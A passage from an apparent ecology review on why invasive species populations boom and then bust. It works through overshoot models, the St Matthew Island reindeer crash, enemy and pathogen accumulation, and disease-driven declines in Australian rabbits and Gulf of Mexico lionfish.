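Researchers are more likely to write up a population that crashes than one that does not change. Strayer and colleagues found that the published studies were few and very unrepresentative of the world's regions, habitats and groups of organisms. Any bust rate calculated from published cases of boom-bust will therefore be too high by an unknown amount. Studies based on routine monitoring avoid most of this problem, so they deserve more weight. Among them, Aagaard and Lockwood's study and the Spanish wetland study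 set a numerical threshold for how far a population must fall to count as a bust, but the European trend studies and the snail study did not.

Only 11 of the 54 studies whose length Strayer and colleagues could establish ran for more than forty years. Short records produce false busts and also miss real ones that come later. If 2 per cent of outbreak populations collapsed each year, a ten-year record would show that 18 per cent had collapsed and a fifty-year record would show 64 per cent. A bust rate therefore means little without the length of the record. Slow-breeding species are a particular problem. Among the Spanish waterbirds, those whose numbers kept rising tended to have longer generations, and forty years may not be long enough to see them fall.

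Williamson's examples came mostly from islands. In Aagaard and Lockwood's data, 14 of 34 declining populations in Hawaii and Puerto Rico collapsed, against two of ten in Los Angeles and Miami. If location made no difference, the ten mainland populations would still include two or fewer collapses about one time in five, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Their own analysis also found that location explained little. Strayer and colleagues suspect that islands and lakes favour busts, because an invader there can exhaust its food and has nowhere else to go, but they offer this as a hypothesis to be tested. If they are right, frequencies from islands will overstate how often populations bust on continents.

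Most alien species that arrive somewhere new fail to establish, as Liebhold and Tobin point out, and hardly anyone sees them fail. Much of what ecologists know about failure comes from deliberate releases, especially of birds. According to *Successful population establishment from small introductions*, the most distinctive pattern in analyses of those releases is that success depends on how many birds people released and how often. In the Spanish wetlands, which provide a rare count of natural attempts, about four in five colonisations failed. Among the scarcer species, an attempt lasted 4.3 years on average, and no wetland smaller than 200 hectares had a lasting success.

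How often invasive populations bust depends heavily on whether these failed introductions count. Most introductions bust if every arrival that disappears is counted, but most don't qualify if a bust requires an earlier boom. The popular claim that the great majority of introduced species die out or settle down is true largely because it includes arrivals that nobody would have called a problem, so it doesn't show what will happen to species that have already multiplied.

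### The range, by criterion

The same records can give a large or small share of populations that bust, depending on the rule used. The figures for exotic birds are ranges because the denominator could be either 68 or 44.

| Criterion | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A high period between two lower ones | Native waterbirds, established at a site | 77% |
| Cumulative count levels off | Mud snails, European sites | 59% |
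| Fall of 90% or more at some point | Exotic birds | 51–80% |
| The same, within ten years | Exotic birds | 35–55% |
| The same, and low for at least three years | Exotic birds | 24–36% |
| The same, and still low or gone at the end of the record | Exotic birds | 18–27% |
| Low start, peak above 50 pairs, final level below half the peak | Native waterbirds, established at a site | 13% |
| The same | Native waterbirds, all arrivals recorded | 2% |

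Established populations usually fall to some extent after a rise. Roughly a quarter to a third of the exotic bird populations studied fell by 90 per cent for at least a few years, and in about a fifth to a quarter of them the fall had not reversed by the last count. The strict definition used for exotic birds did not require a boom, and the one used for waterbirds required a loss of only half the population, so neither describes a full boom and bust. Requiring both a real outbreak and a 90 per cent collapse would give a smaller share in either sample, but neither study reports that figure. The bird data include only two collapses of invaders on continents, both in Miami.

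## Overshoot: populations that exhaust what they live on

An invasive population can cause its own bust by eating its food or destroying its shelter faster than either recovers. The logistic equation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that crowding slows growth immediately, so growth depends on the current number of animals. In real populations, the effect is usually delayed. A calf born in a good year still needs food in the bad years that follow, and a pasture can keep a herd fat until shortly before it fails.

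### A brake that acts late

The simplest way to represent this is to put a delay, T, into the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t−T)/K)

The brake depends on N(t−T), the size of the population T years ago. When the population reaches K, the brake is still set by that earlier, smaller size, so growth continues for another T years. The population then falls until T years after it has dropped back through K.

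The size of these swings depends only on rT, the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If rT is below about 0.37 (1/e), the population approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots and settles through smaller and smaller swings. Above 1.57, it cycles indefinitely. The table shows the population from the first section, with ten founders, an r of 0.5 a year and a K of 10,000, under three different delays.

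| Delay | rT | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.25 | Numbers rise smoothly to 10,000 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | Numbers peak at about 10,080, then settle at 10,000 |
| 4 years | 2 | Numbers pass 10,000 around year 14, peak near 29,000 around year 18, fall to about 660 around year 25, and then repeat the cycle about every 17.6 years |

With a one-year delay, the overshoot is under 1 per cent, too small for a field count to detect. With a four-year delay, the population falls by nearly 98 per cent within seven years. Falls reach 90 per cent when rT is about 1.8, which for this population means a delay of 3.6 years. A slow breeder with an r of 0.05 would need a delay of more than thirty years to cycle, while an insect with an r of 5 would need a delay of less than four months.

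Strayer and colleagues suggest that introduced populations may be especially prone to this kind of bust. Leaving its enemies behind raises an invader's growth rate, r, and its founders often have an unbalanced mix of ages. They add that in extreme cases the population may die out after a large swing. In the equation the population never reaches zero, but on an island with a K of 100, the trough in the last row of the table would be six or seven animals, and one storm could kill them all.

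The delayed equation does not account well for solitary busts because it keeps K fixed. After every crash the habitat is as rich as before, so the population booms and busts again. For numbers to fall and stay down, the population must lower K.

### A stock and a flow

Whether it can do so depends on how its food renews itself. Some food arrives as a flow, such as grass that grows back every summer. Other food is a stock that has built up over decades, such as a thick mat of lichen. Animals can live on a flow indefinitely, up to a fixed number. A stock can feed far more of them for a while, and its size is no guide to how many it can feed for long. A common equation for a stock is

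dS/dt = gS(1 − S/M) − E

where S is the stock, M the most that the place can hold, g its fastest rate of regrowth and E the amount that animals eat each year. Regrowth is greatest when half the stock is left, and it then equals gM/4. If the animals eat more than that every year, the stock must eventually run out.

Suppose an island supplies a flow of 500 winter rations a year, each enough to keep one animal alive until spring. It also holds a stock of 10,000 rations with a g of 0.05, so it can regrow by at most 125 rations a year. The island can therefore feed no more than 625 animals permanently. Thirty animals arrive and increase by 30 per cent a year. They eat the flow first and then the stock, and any animal without a ration dies. The table gives the number alive each spring, with and without the stock.

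| Year | Herd with the flow only | Herd with flow and stock | Stock left after winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 414 | 414 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 500 | 699 | 9,765 |
| 14 | 500 | 1,181 | 8,717 |
| 16 | 500 | 1,996 | 6,328 |
| 18 | 500 | 3,374 | 1,599 |
| 19 | 500 | 2,166 | 0 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The herd without the food stock levels off in year 11. The herd with it grows to more than five times what the island can support, then loses 85 per cent of its animals in two winters. In year 16, nearly two thirds of the stock remains and every animal is well fed, but three winters later the stock is gone. The model's assumption that some animals get a full ration and others none helps the herd survive. If the animals shared the food equally, the 2,816 that enter the last winter would each get less than a fifth of what they need, and all might die.

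In a 1970 study of Himalayan thar, goat-like animals introduced to New Zealand, the ecologist Graeme Caughley built on earlier work by Thane Riney to propose a gentler course for large herbivores released on new range. In their scheme, the population grows to a peak, stops growing, declines, and then fluctuates around a steady level. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), stress that Caughley proposed the four stages as a hypothesis to test, and that neither he nor Riney claimed that every such population must crash.

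### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The reindeer of St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea, are the textbook example of overshoot. In August 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 29 yearlings there, 24 of them female, as an emergency food supply for the men at a radio station. The Coast Guard soon abandoned the station, leaving the reindeer on an island with no wolves and no other large grazers. The wildlife biologist David Klein visited in 1957, 1963 and 1966 and described the herd's rise and fall in a 1968 paper, which *St. Matthew Island* (Lee, 2023) reproduces.

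| Summer | Reindeer | Per square kilometre | Average change since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.1 | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 4 | +34% a year |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 18 | +28% a year |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.1 | −99% in all |

The first growth rate matches the one in the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958), which reported on Klein's first visit. The 1957 figure is slightly uncertain because Klein counted 1,226 animals on foot and added a tenth for those he had missed. In 1963 he covered the whole island by helicopter.

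Klein's 1968 paper cites a 1929 estimate that a range can safely carry 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile. At that density, the whole of St Matthew could carry 2,000 to 2,300 animals, or about half as many without the bare rock that may cover half the island. At the growth rate in the table, the herd passed even 2,300 by about 1960, but it kept growing fast for another three years.

It could do so because it was eating an accumulated stock of lichen. In 1957 the reindeer were in excellent condition, with females 24 to 53 per cent heavier than those in domestic herds, although the lichen on their main wintering grounds was already badly damaged. By 1963 adult females weighed 38 per cent less than in 1957 and adult males 43 per cent less, which brought them down to the weight of domestic reindeer. On neighbouring Hall Island, which reindeer never reached, the lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimetres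 deep. On St Matthew's old wintering grounds it was seldom deeper than one centimetre, and most of it was loose fragments that the reindeer had trampled and the wind was blowing away.

Klein measured the loss in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1987). In eight small plots, lichen covered 74 per cent of the ground in 1957 and 13 per cent in 1963. By 1985, after more than two decades with almost no grazing, cover had returned to 31 per cent. But the living lichen weighed only 8 per cent as much as on Hall Island, and most of it belonged to species that reindeer like less. He concluded that the herd had been using up a supply of lichen, only a fraction of which could regrow each year.

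Nobody saw the herd die. In May 1964 an aircraft crew looked for reindeer and found none, which Klein attributed at the time to the plane's speed. In August 1965 Coast Guard hunters found about forty, along with skeletons already bleached white. Klein examined the bones in 1966. The marrow cavities held no trace of fat, which normally lasts five years or more after death, so the animals had starved. The size of the foetuses among the bones of pregnant females showed that these females had died in late February and March 1964. All but one of the 42 survivors appeared to be female, and the only male Klein found was probably infertile. No calves had been born since the crash, and the last reindeer died in about 1982.

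### What the winter of 1963–64 contributed

Klein attributed the die-off to four causes acting together: the lichen was gone, too many animals were competing for the remaining food, they entered the winter in relatively poor condition, and the snow was extreme. Miller and colleagues argued that the weather alone would have made the herd crash that winter, even with its lichen intact.

Miller and colleagues first examined the evidence that hunger was already slowing the herd's growth. Klein had reported that the number of fawns per 100 adult females fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963. Miller's group traced the 75 to a sample of 219 animals that Klein had earlier rejected as biased. The 1957 estimate for the whole herd was 60, the same as in 1963. The yearling figures are too inconsistent to settle the matter, at 40 per 100 females in 1957, 26 in the 1963 sample and 65 among the skeletons.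 The drop in growth from 34 to 28 per cent a year need not reflect hunger either. The founders were young and mostly female, so the herd could have grown by 83 per cent in its first year and 68 per cent in its second. After that, a steady 28 per cent a year is enough to reach both later counts.

This correction is convincing, and Klein's own figures support it. He estimated from the age ratios that the herd was growing by 29 per cent a year in 1957 and 17 per cent in 1963. If the growth rate had fallen steadily between those years, there would have been only about 4,700 reindeer by 1963, not 6,000. The loss of lichen had not yet had much effect on the herd's numbers, whatever it was doing to the animals' weight.

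Miller and colleagues also argued that food shortage kills a herd over years, not in one winter. On St Paul Island, south-east of St Matthew, an introduced herd peaked in 1938 and took twelve years to shrink almost to nothing, losing less than 7 per cent in the first year and 36 per cent in the second. The delayed logistic equation gives a similar picture. For a herd growing as fast as St Matthew's, it never produces a fall of much more than 40 per cent in a year, even with a delay long enough to make rT equal 2. But Miller and colleagues go too far in claiming that no effect of crowding could cause an extreme crash in the first year of a decline, since a herd that exhausts a food stock can starve very quickly. For that to happen, nearly all its food would have to run out at once, and on St Matthew the sedges and grasses, which reindeer also eat in winter, were increasing.

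Snow can starve reindeer and caribou, which are the same species, without any overcrowding. Peary caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic declined by 78 per cent in 1995–96 and 83 per cent the next year, from densities of 0.11 and 0.03 animals per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St Matthew. According to Radio Canada International's *Arctic Cold Case* (2021), NASA scientists used satellite data to show that unusually dense snow had starved dozens of caribou on Prince Charles Island, also in Arctic Canada, in 2016. They then found a similar explanation for St Matthew in the records of 1963–64. These cases show that such a winter can kill on its own, but not that it would have killed 99 per cent of a herd that still had its lichen.

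The neighbouring islands are the best test because they went through the same winter. Klein reported that most of the reindeer on St Paul survived it, and that on Nunivak, where the snow lay 48 inches deep in April, many died but there was no mass die-off. The survival of St Paul's herd is a serious difficulty for Miller and colleagues, who put that island's total snowfall that winter at 2.6 metres and argued that this much snow, or considerably less, would have wiped out St Matthew's herd if it lay all winter.

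The comparison is imperfect because St Matthew is farther north and usually has more snow than St Paul, and nobody knows whether rain had sealed St Matthew's plants under ice. By Miller and colleagues' figures, St Paul's herd had also lost about 40 per cent of its animals the winter before, which would have left roughly four per square kilometre. But if a sparse herd survived a record winter that killed a dense one, the difference in density is one of the likelier reasons.

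Overgrazing could also have made the snow more deadly. In winter, reindeer on St Matthew can feed only where the wind keeps the ground nearly clear, and the herd had already stripped the lichen from those places. The deeper the snow elsewhere, the more the animals depended on them. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes how Klein later reconstructed the winter with two climatologists, John Walsh and Martha Shulski. They found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964 and a record snowfall on St Paul, which they put at 140 inches (3.6 metres), a metre more than Miller and colleagues did. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was "already depleted".

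On this evidence, the winter explains when the herd collapsed and why it took only weeks. Overgrazing probably explains much of why St Matthew lost nearly every animal when its neighbours did not. Miller and colleagues also expected the loss of lichen to reduce the herd eventually, but over several years and perhaps by much less than 99 per cent. So St Matthew is good evidence that a herd can outgrow its food supply, but poor evidence of how far and how fast numbers then fall in normal weather.

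### Invaders that spoil their own habitat

An invader can also damage something it needs other than food. Strayer and colleagues point out that timing is critical here too, because a species that quickly makes a place unfit for itself never booms. A boom followed by a bust requires damage that builds up slowly, and the bust usually happens only once because the place does not recover soon.

The best-studied example is the rusty crayfish, which anglers released as live bait in the lakes of northern Wisconsin in the mid-twentieth century. It digs up water plants and clips their stems while hunting for insects and snails. Eric Larson, David Lodge and colleagues tracked its numbers in 17 lakes from 1972 to 2017 in a study published in 2019. According to the University of Illinois' *Invasive crayfish sabotages its own success, study says*, numbers were declining in about half the lakes. The researchers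 compared the population records with underwater camera surveys of the lake beds from the mid-2000s and found that crayfish had declined only where the bottom was muddy or sandy. Where there were plenty of rocks, the population stayed high or was still growing.

Their explanation is that crayfish need somewhere to hide from fish, otters and wading birds. Crayfish prefer gaps between rocks, but shelter among plants where there are no rocks. In some lakes, the share of trap sites with plants fell from 50–60 per cent to about 5 per cent. In a lake without rocks, the crayfish had therefore removed their only protection from the predators that, in this account, killed them.

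The contrast between rocky and muddy lakes is stronger evidence than most published busts have, because it explains why some populations fell and others did not. But it is a comparison between lakes, not an experiment, and lakes with different bottoms may differ in other ways. Larson said at the time that parasites, predatory fish and the weather might also be contributing.

Larson has since become more cautious about the cause. In a conference abstract, *Is the rusty crayfish (Faxonius rusticus) a transient invader?*, Larson (2026) reports that the crayfish have declined in both number and body size, reducing their impact, but that the causes "remain poorly known". Smaller bodies would fit a shortage of food, as they did in the reindeer, but they could have other causes. Flood, Loftus and Trexler (2024), in *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?*, cite a study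 in which water plants recovered fully after 33 years of crayfish decline. If loss of shelter were the whole explanation, the crayfish should increase again as the plants return, but Larson mentions no such rebound in his abstract.

Smooth cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, is a salt-marsh grass that spoils its habitat by building it up. It invaded the estuary of the Yangtze River in China, where Tang and colleagues followed it for 16 years in a study that Strayer and colleagues summarise. It increased for five years and then declined. Sediment had collected in the grass bed and raised it, so the tide covered the plants for less time each year, and dead stems piled up among the living ones. The study covered only one part of an estuary, and the decline on a bed that had risen too high is weak evidence of how cordgrass would do on lower mud nearby.

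The Nootka lupin in Iceland adds nitrogen to the soil, which eventually favours cow parsley, another introduced plant that may then replace the lupin. Some invading earthworms in north-eastern North America may boom and bust as they eat the leaf litter that had built up on forest floors before they came. Their case is closest to the reindeer's, because once they have eaten the accumulated litter, they have only each autumn's new leaves.

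### When depletion does not cause a bust

Many invaders reduce their food supply without collapsing. Harris, Fogg and colleagues (2020) report in *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* that the Indo-Pacific lionfish, a predatory reef fish, increased rapidly in the northern Gulf from 2010 to 2014 and then levelled off until 2017. They suggest that competition among lionfish and local shortages of prey may have stopped the growth. Where lionfish are dense, they travel farther to feed, eat one another more often, grow more slowly and are thinner. These effects begin as soon as the fish become crowded, so population growth slows early and there is little overshoot. Numbers crashed in 2018, but this followed the appearance of a skin disease, not a failure of the food supply.

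The renewal rate of the food matters most. In the island model above, the herd that had only a flow of food levelled off at 500. On a real island, food that grows back every year limits how far the population falls, if the animals can reach it in winter. Klein noted that in the 1950s the reindeer introduced to South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, appeared to have stabilised at about 4,000. Those on Atka and Umnak, in the Aleutian Islands, seemed not to have suffered large die-offs either, although their records were poor. All three islands have milder winters than St Matthew, so these herds may have avoided a crash because they could reach their food all year.

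An invader that can switch to other foods is also less likely to crash. Rats and house mice, which eat almost anything, have reached many islands in temperate and tropical regions, and Klein observed that their populations usually stay fairly stable once established. But a second food helps only if there is enough of it. In *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, Klein describes two pairs of wolves released in 1960 on an island with many deer and no other large predators. They increased to 13 in four years and sharply reduced the deer population. They also ate harbour seals, but by 1968 only one wolf was left. On Isle Royale in Lake Superior, a much larger island, wolves that lived on moose had stabilised at a number that matched their food supply when Klein wrote in 1968.

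Wild caribou on the mainland rarely strip their range as the St Matthew herd did. Klein attributed this partly to wolves and partly to migration. A herd that moves on gives the lichen time to recover, but animals on a small island have nowhere to go, and rusty crayfish are similarly confined to their lakes. But emigration does not protect a population when food becomes unavailable across the whole region at once. The Peary caribou of Bathurst Island can walk over the sea ice to other islands, yet their number fell by an estimated 97 per cent between the winter of 1994–95 and the summer of 1997.

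## Enemies, diseases and rival invaders that arrive later

According to Strayer and colleagues, ecologists probably blame busts in invasive populations on a gain in enemies more often than on any other cause. In this explanation, an invader arrives without most of the predators, parasites and diseases that attacked it at home. It then gains enemies as some follow it from its native range and some local species learn or evolve to attack it, a process ecologists call enemy accumulation. Its losses rise, and eventually its numbers fall. There is good evidence for the early steps but little evidence that these losses cause the population to decline.

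### Arriving without enemies

A few founders are unlikely to bring every disease of their species with them. *Diversity and pathogenicity of Alternaria species* cites a study of 473 plant species taken from Europe to the United States. On average, each was infected by 84 per cent fewer kinds of fungus and 24 per cent fewer kinds of virus there than in Europe. Animals show a similar pattern. *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions* reports that bank voles introduced to Ireland carry fewer species of pathogen than Ireland's native wood mice, and fewer kinds of bacteria than bank voles in their home range.

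Invasive plants with fewer enemies do not necessarily suffer less damage from them. *When the novelty wears off*, a 2025 review of plant invasions, reports little evidence that invasive plants suffer less damage or grow better than native ones, and more findings against enemy release than for it. Johnsongrass, a weed of American farmland and natural areas, never escaped its original diseases and has since gained new ones, but it is still a serious pest. If a plant's boom depended little on the absence of enemies, enemies that arrive later are unlikely to end it.

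An invader with few enemies may evolve to put less into defence and more into growth and seed. This would speed up its boom but leave it poorly protected when enemies return. Ecologists call this shift the evolution of increased competitive ability.

### Enemies that gather

One year after the round goby, a small European fish, became established in the Great Lakes, it had far fewer parasites than in its native range. Fifteen years later its parasite load was comparable to that in its native range, as Harris and colleagues note in their lionfish study. For plants, enemy release can last as little as 50 years, according to a meta-analysis cited in *When the novelty wears off*.

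How fast an introduced plant acquires enemies depends partly on what else grows nearby. *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig and colleagues, 2020) compares two groups of trees planted in South Africa. Eucalyptus has 26 recorded pathogens there, 23 from abroad and three from native trees. Pines have been in the country longer but have only eight. Pine diseases tend to attack only conifers, and South Africa has no native pines and few other conifers that could pass diseases to them. People ship both groups around the world for plantations, along with their diseases, so a weed that arrived once by accident may acquire enemies more slowly.

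Japanese stiltgrass, an Asian grass that forms dense stands in American woods, appears to have gone almost a century without disease. It arrived in the early 1900s, and nobody recorded a pathogen on it in the United States until 2010, when plant pathologists described leaf-spot fungi of the genus *Bipolaris*. A survey of more than 80 sites in 18 states then found the fungi widespread, and the best predictor of infection was how long the grass had been at a site. Disease may have begun before 2010, however, since few pathologists study weeds outside farmland.

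Flory and Clay (2013), in *Pathogen accumulation and long-term dynamics of plant invasions*, report that the diversity of pathogens on abundant introduced hosts increases with time since arrival, the size of the host's range and the variety of habitats it occupies. Older invaders have usually had time to spread widely, so the correlation with age may partly reflect the number of places where they could acquire pathogens.

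### Does the soil turn against them?

To find out whether enemies do more harm as they gather, ecologists have relied heavily on pot experiments. They grow a plant in field soil so that the microbes that live on it multiply, then grow the same species again in that soil and in soil from under other species. The difference is the plant–soil feedback, which one common formula measures as

feedback = ln(mass in own soil / mass in other soil)

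A plant that weighs 8 grams in its own soil and 10 grams in the other soil has a feedback of −0.22. The negative sign means that the plant has made its own soil worse for itself, often because root diseases have built up there.

Diez, Dickie and colleagues (2010), in *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species*, found that the longer ago a plant species had established in New Zealand, the more negative its soil feedback was. Feedback was also more negative in widespread species and less negative in locally abundant ones. The researchers infer that plants gather harmful soil organisms as they spread and that these organisms can limit the plants' local abundance. The link with abundance could also arise if plants that happen to tolerate the local soil become abundant.

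In the Netherlands, exotic plants that arrived long ago dominate their plots less often than recent arrivals do, so the country is a good place to test whether soil enemies are responsible. Speek, Schaminée and colleagues (2015), in *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time*, studied 20 species that had arrived between 75 and 400 years earlier. Local dominance, the share of the vegetation plots containing a species in which it covered more than a tenth of the ground, ranged from 5 to 38 per cent. They found no detectable relationship between plant–soil feedback, the effect a plant has on its own growth by changing the soil, and either time since arrival or local dominance.

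Speek and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. Each growing phase lasted only six weeks, and all the soil came from one nature reserve on the river Waal, where six of the 20 species do not grow. Soil organisms adapt to a plant locally, but the arrival dates and dominance figures were for the whole country. These are good reasons not to take the result as a refutation, although the New Zealand study also used national dates and found the effect.

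Later work in New Zealand did not support it either. *The influence of residence time and geographic extent* (2018) compares how 11 European clovers grew in soil from New Zealand and from their native Spain and Britain. On average, the clovers had escaped some harmful soil organisms in New Zealand, though most species did about equally well in soil from either range. The clovers that had been in New Zealand longest had lost no more of this advantage than the others.

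All three studies compare different species, and those that arrived early may differ from later arrivals in other ways. *Alien plant fitness is limited by functional trade‐offs* makes this point about plants that reached Europe before 1500. Many are weeds adapted to ploughed fields, where they avoid much of the competition, and may always have been weaker competitors than recent arrivals. A correlation with time since arrival could therefore appear even if no enemies had accumulated.

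Comparing old and new stands of one species avoids the problem. Speek and colleagues cite a Czech study of this kind, in which giant hogweed developed negative feedback in fields it had occupied for some decades. Day, Dunfield and Antunes (2015), in *Temporal dynamics of plant–soil feedback and root‐associated fungal communities*, found no such feedback in *Vincetoxicum rossicum*, a vine that has invaded Ontario. Soil organisms helped the vine grow whether they came from places it had occupied for about a century, for 50 to 60 years or for under 12 years, or from places it had not reached. DNA from the roots revealed many known plant pathogens but no build-up at the older sites, although the vine has declined in some localities.

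The results are about evenly split, so enemies accumulate in the soil around some plants but not others. This accumulation may also take longer than most studies can cover. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates how strongly native communities hold back alien plants that have been present for 6 to 523 years. Resistance weakens with time, then strengthens after about 200 years. The statistical support for this curve is marginal (P = 0.048), and this analysis too compares different species.

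### From heavier losses to smaller numbers

Stiltgrass provides some of the clearest evidence that accumulated enemies harm an invader. When researchers sprayed plots in Indiana and West Virginia with fungicide, the grass grew larger and produced more seed, so fungi had been limiting both. *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016) suggests that the fungi may suppress the grass in the long run, but this is a forecast, since the paper also describes the grass as rapidly colonising habitats throughout the eastern United States. The fungi also infect native plants nearby, and Goss and colleagues warn that these may suffer more than the invader.

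A plant can lose much of its seed without becoming rarer. Imagine a patch with room for 1,000 plants of an annual grass, each producing 100 seeds, or 100,000 in all. If a fungus destroys 90 per cent of the seeds, the remaining 10,000 are still enough to fill the patch. The grass thins out only when the fungus destroys more than 99 per cent. Animals that produce many young can absorb losses in the same way, as zebra mussels in the Hudson did when blue crabs began eating far more of them.

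Soil enemies might even help a plant to spread. Yellow starthistle, a Eurasian weed, had significant negative feedback only in soil from Argentina and California, where it is spreading fastest, according to *Range-Expanding Populations of a Globally Introduced Weed Experience Negative Plant-Soil Feedbacks*. Its seedlings may do better just outside an established stand than within it, which would push the stand outward. Alternatively, soil organisms may have little effect on the invasion.

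Goss and colleagues know of few cases in which a pathogen regulates an invasive plant population, although disease often limits crops. They attribute the difference to the uniformity of crops. In 1970 a leaf blight destroyed 15 per cent of the United States maize crop because farmers had planted hybrids that shared the same susceptible cytoplasm. Invasive plants usually grow in scattered patches among other species and have more genetic variety. Many also have a store of dormant seed that can refill a patch after a bad year.

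### The density a disease needs

A disease that passes directly from one animal to another also has a limit of its own, because it needs enough hosts within reach. In the classic epidemiological models that Goss and colleagues refer to, it can spread only above a threshold density:

N_T = (a + b + v) / β

Here a is the rate at which the disease kills infected animals, b the rate at which they die of other causes, and v the rate at which they recover. The transmission rate, β, is the rate at which one infected animal infects each susceptible animal in a given area.

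The formula follows from counting new cases. An infected animal stays infectious until it dies or recovers, which takes 1/(a + b + v) on average. Among N susceptible animals, it causes βN new infections per unit of time, or βN/(a + b + v) in total. The disease spreads if this total is above one, which requires N to be greater than N_T.

If a is 45 a year, b is 1 and v is 4, an infected animal is infectious for about a week and has a 90 per cent chance of dying of the disease. If β is 0.125, with density measured in animals per square kilometre, the threshold is 50/0.125, or 400. At a density of 300, each case leads to 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out. At a density of 1,000, each early case leads to 2.5 others.

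The epidemic continues after the number of susceptible animals falls to 400. About 230 animals are infected then, and although each infects fewer than one other, together they infect hundreds more. Within a few months the population has fallen by 82 per cent to 179 animals, of which about 107 escaped infection and about 71 recovered and are immune. At this density a new case would infect only about 0.27 others, so the disease dies out. As the survivors breed, the number of susceptible animals rises past 400 again, and one infected newcomer can start another epidemic. The population is therefore expected to boom and bust repeatedly, though a small group of survivors may die out by chance.

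A deadlier disease needs a denser population to persist, because infected animals that die sooner infect fewer others. If the death rate from the disease, a, doubles to 90, the threshold density rises to 760, and if a falls to 20, the threshold falls to 200. A strain that kills more slowly can therefore persist in a population too sparse for a deadlier one.

The threshold matters less when a disease can reach scattered hosts. Insects that carry plant viruses may seek out even rare plants, and a pathogen that infects several species can survive in one while another is scarce. A disease can also die out in one patch of a population and return from another. From 1989 to 1993, researchers followed a smut fungus in nearly 500 roadside populations of white campion, a European plant that has invaded North America. The fungus was present in 16 to 19 per cent of them throughout.

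### Australia's rabbits

Disease can sharply reduce an established invader's numbers, as it has twice with Australia's rabbits. People introduced the myxoma virus in the 1950s and rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in 1995, and Harris and colleagues report that each reduced rabbit densities by more than 90 per cent. Both times, the rabbits and the virus adapted to each other, a process called coevolution, and rabbit numbers recovered. Outbreaks of both diseases still recur, with death rates that vary by region and season.

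A population that can double every year recovers from a 90 per cent fall in a little over three years, if nothing else kills the extra animals. Even the second virus, which arrived some four decades after the first, did not cause a one-off bust.

The rabbits, sometimes cited as an invader that disease brought under control, declined because of deliberate human action, as the malaria mosquito did in Brazil. Virologists and pest managers choose a virus for release because it is highly lethal to the target species, whereas a disease that arrives by accident may do little harm. The case therefore supports only the narrower claim that a sufficiently lethal new enemy can cause a bust. Natural and deliberate infection also differ in plants. Goss and colleagues think that pathogens may be effective against invasive plants where people can artificially increase the dose, as some researchers have proposed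 for a rust fungus on Canada thistle.

### Lionfish in the Gulf of Mexico

The lionfish of the northern Gulf of Mexico are a better test, because nobody released a disease to control them. On 5 August 2017, lionfish with ulcers deep enough to expose muscle were found on artificial reefs off Florida. That month, 395 of the 988 fish examined (40 per cent) had ulcers. Harris and colleagues had already been surveying lionfish there with remotely operated underwater vehicles. In earlier experiments, researchers had reduced lionfish numbers on some of the reefs.

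| Reefs | Lionfish per 100 m², October–November 2017 | October–December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, Okaloosa County, never thinned | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| Artificial, Okaloosa County, thinned in 2016 | 15.6 | 10.4 |
| Artificial, Escambia County, never thinned | 31.7 | 7.3 |
| Artificial, Escambia County, thinned in 2014 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Natural | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The crowded reefs lost about three quarters of their lionfish in a year, while the thinned ones lost between a third and a half. Harris and colleagues take this as a sign that the disease spread more easily where the fish were dense, as the threshold formula predicts.

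Their own figures also raise some problems for that reading. Natural reefs had almost a hundred times fewer lionfish per unit of area than the crowded artificial ones, yet lost at least as large a share. The thinned reefs in Okaloosa were still refilling when the ulcers appeared, rising from 4 fish per 100 square metres in February 2017 to 15.6 in October, so newcomers may have hidden some of their losses. Ulcers were down to 14 per cent of fish by December 2017 and below 3 per cent from January to October 2018, yet numbers on the crowded Okaloosa reefs kept falling, from 13.9 in March 2018 to 5.7 in October.

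Sick fish that die quickly would not appear in the samples, which could explain the low figures. The disease may also have reduced breeding. Ulcerated females weighed about 9 per cent less for their length than healthy ones, and the outbreak peaked in August, when females normally carry the most eggs. In May 2018 young fish made up only 6 per cent of the lionfish sampled, compared with 21 to 39 per cent in May of the four previous years.

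Harris and colleagues call their evidence correlative, and pathologists had not identified an infectious cause. Fishing is an unlikely alternative. Commercial landings grew about eightfold between 2015 and 2017, but by one estimate only a hundredfold increase would substantially reduce the regional population. No one had found lionfish in the stomachs of the northern Gulf's native predators either. Hurricane Irma is harder to rule out. It passed a month after the first ulcers appeared, and an upwelling of cold water cooled the sea bed by more than 11°C. The bottom stayed warm enough for lionfish, but nobody knows how the cooling affected fish that were already sick.

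Lionfish have also declined without any known disease. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* cites a study of 64 reefs in the Bahamas where nobody fished for or removed them. Their numbers grew by about 70 per cent a year, levelled off for two to more than seven years, and then, on some reefs, fell by as much as 99 per cent within four years. Harris and colleagues date decreases in parts of the Bahamas to between 2012 and 2015, before the first report of ulcers. Whatever caused those declines could also have acted in the Gulf.

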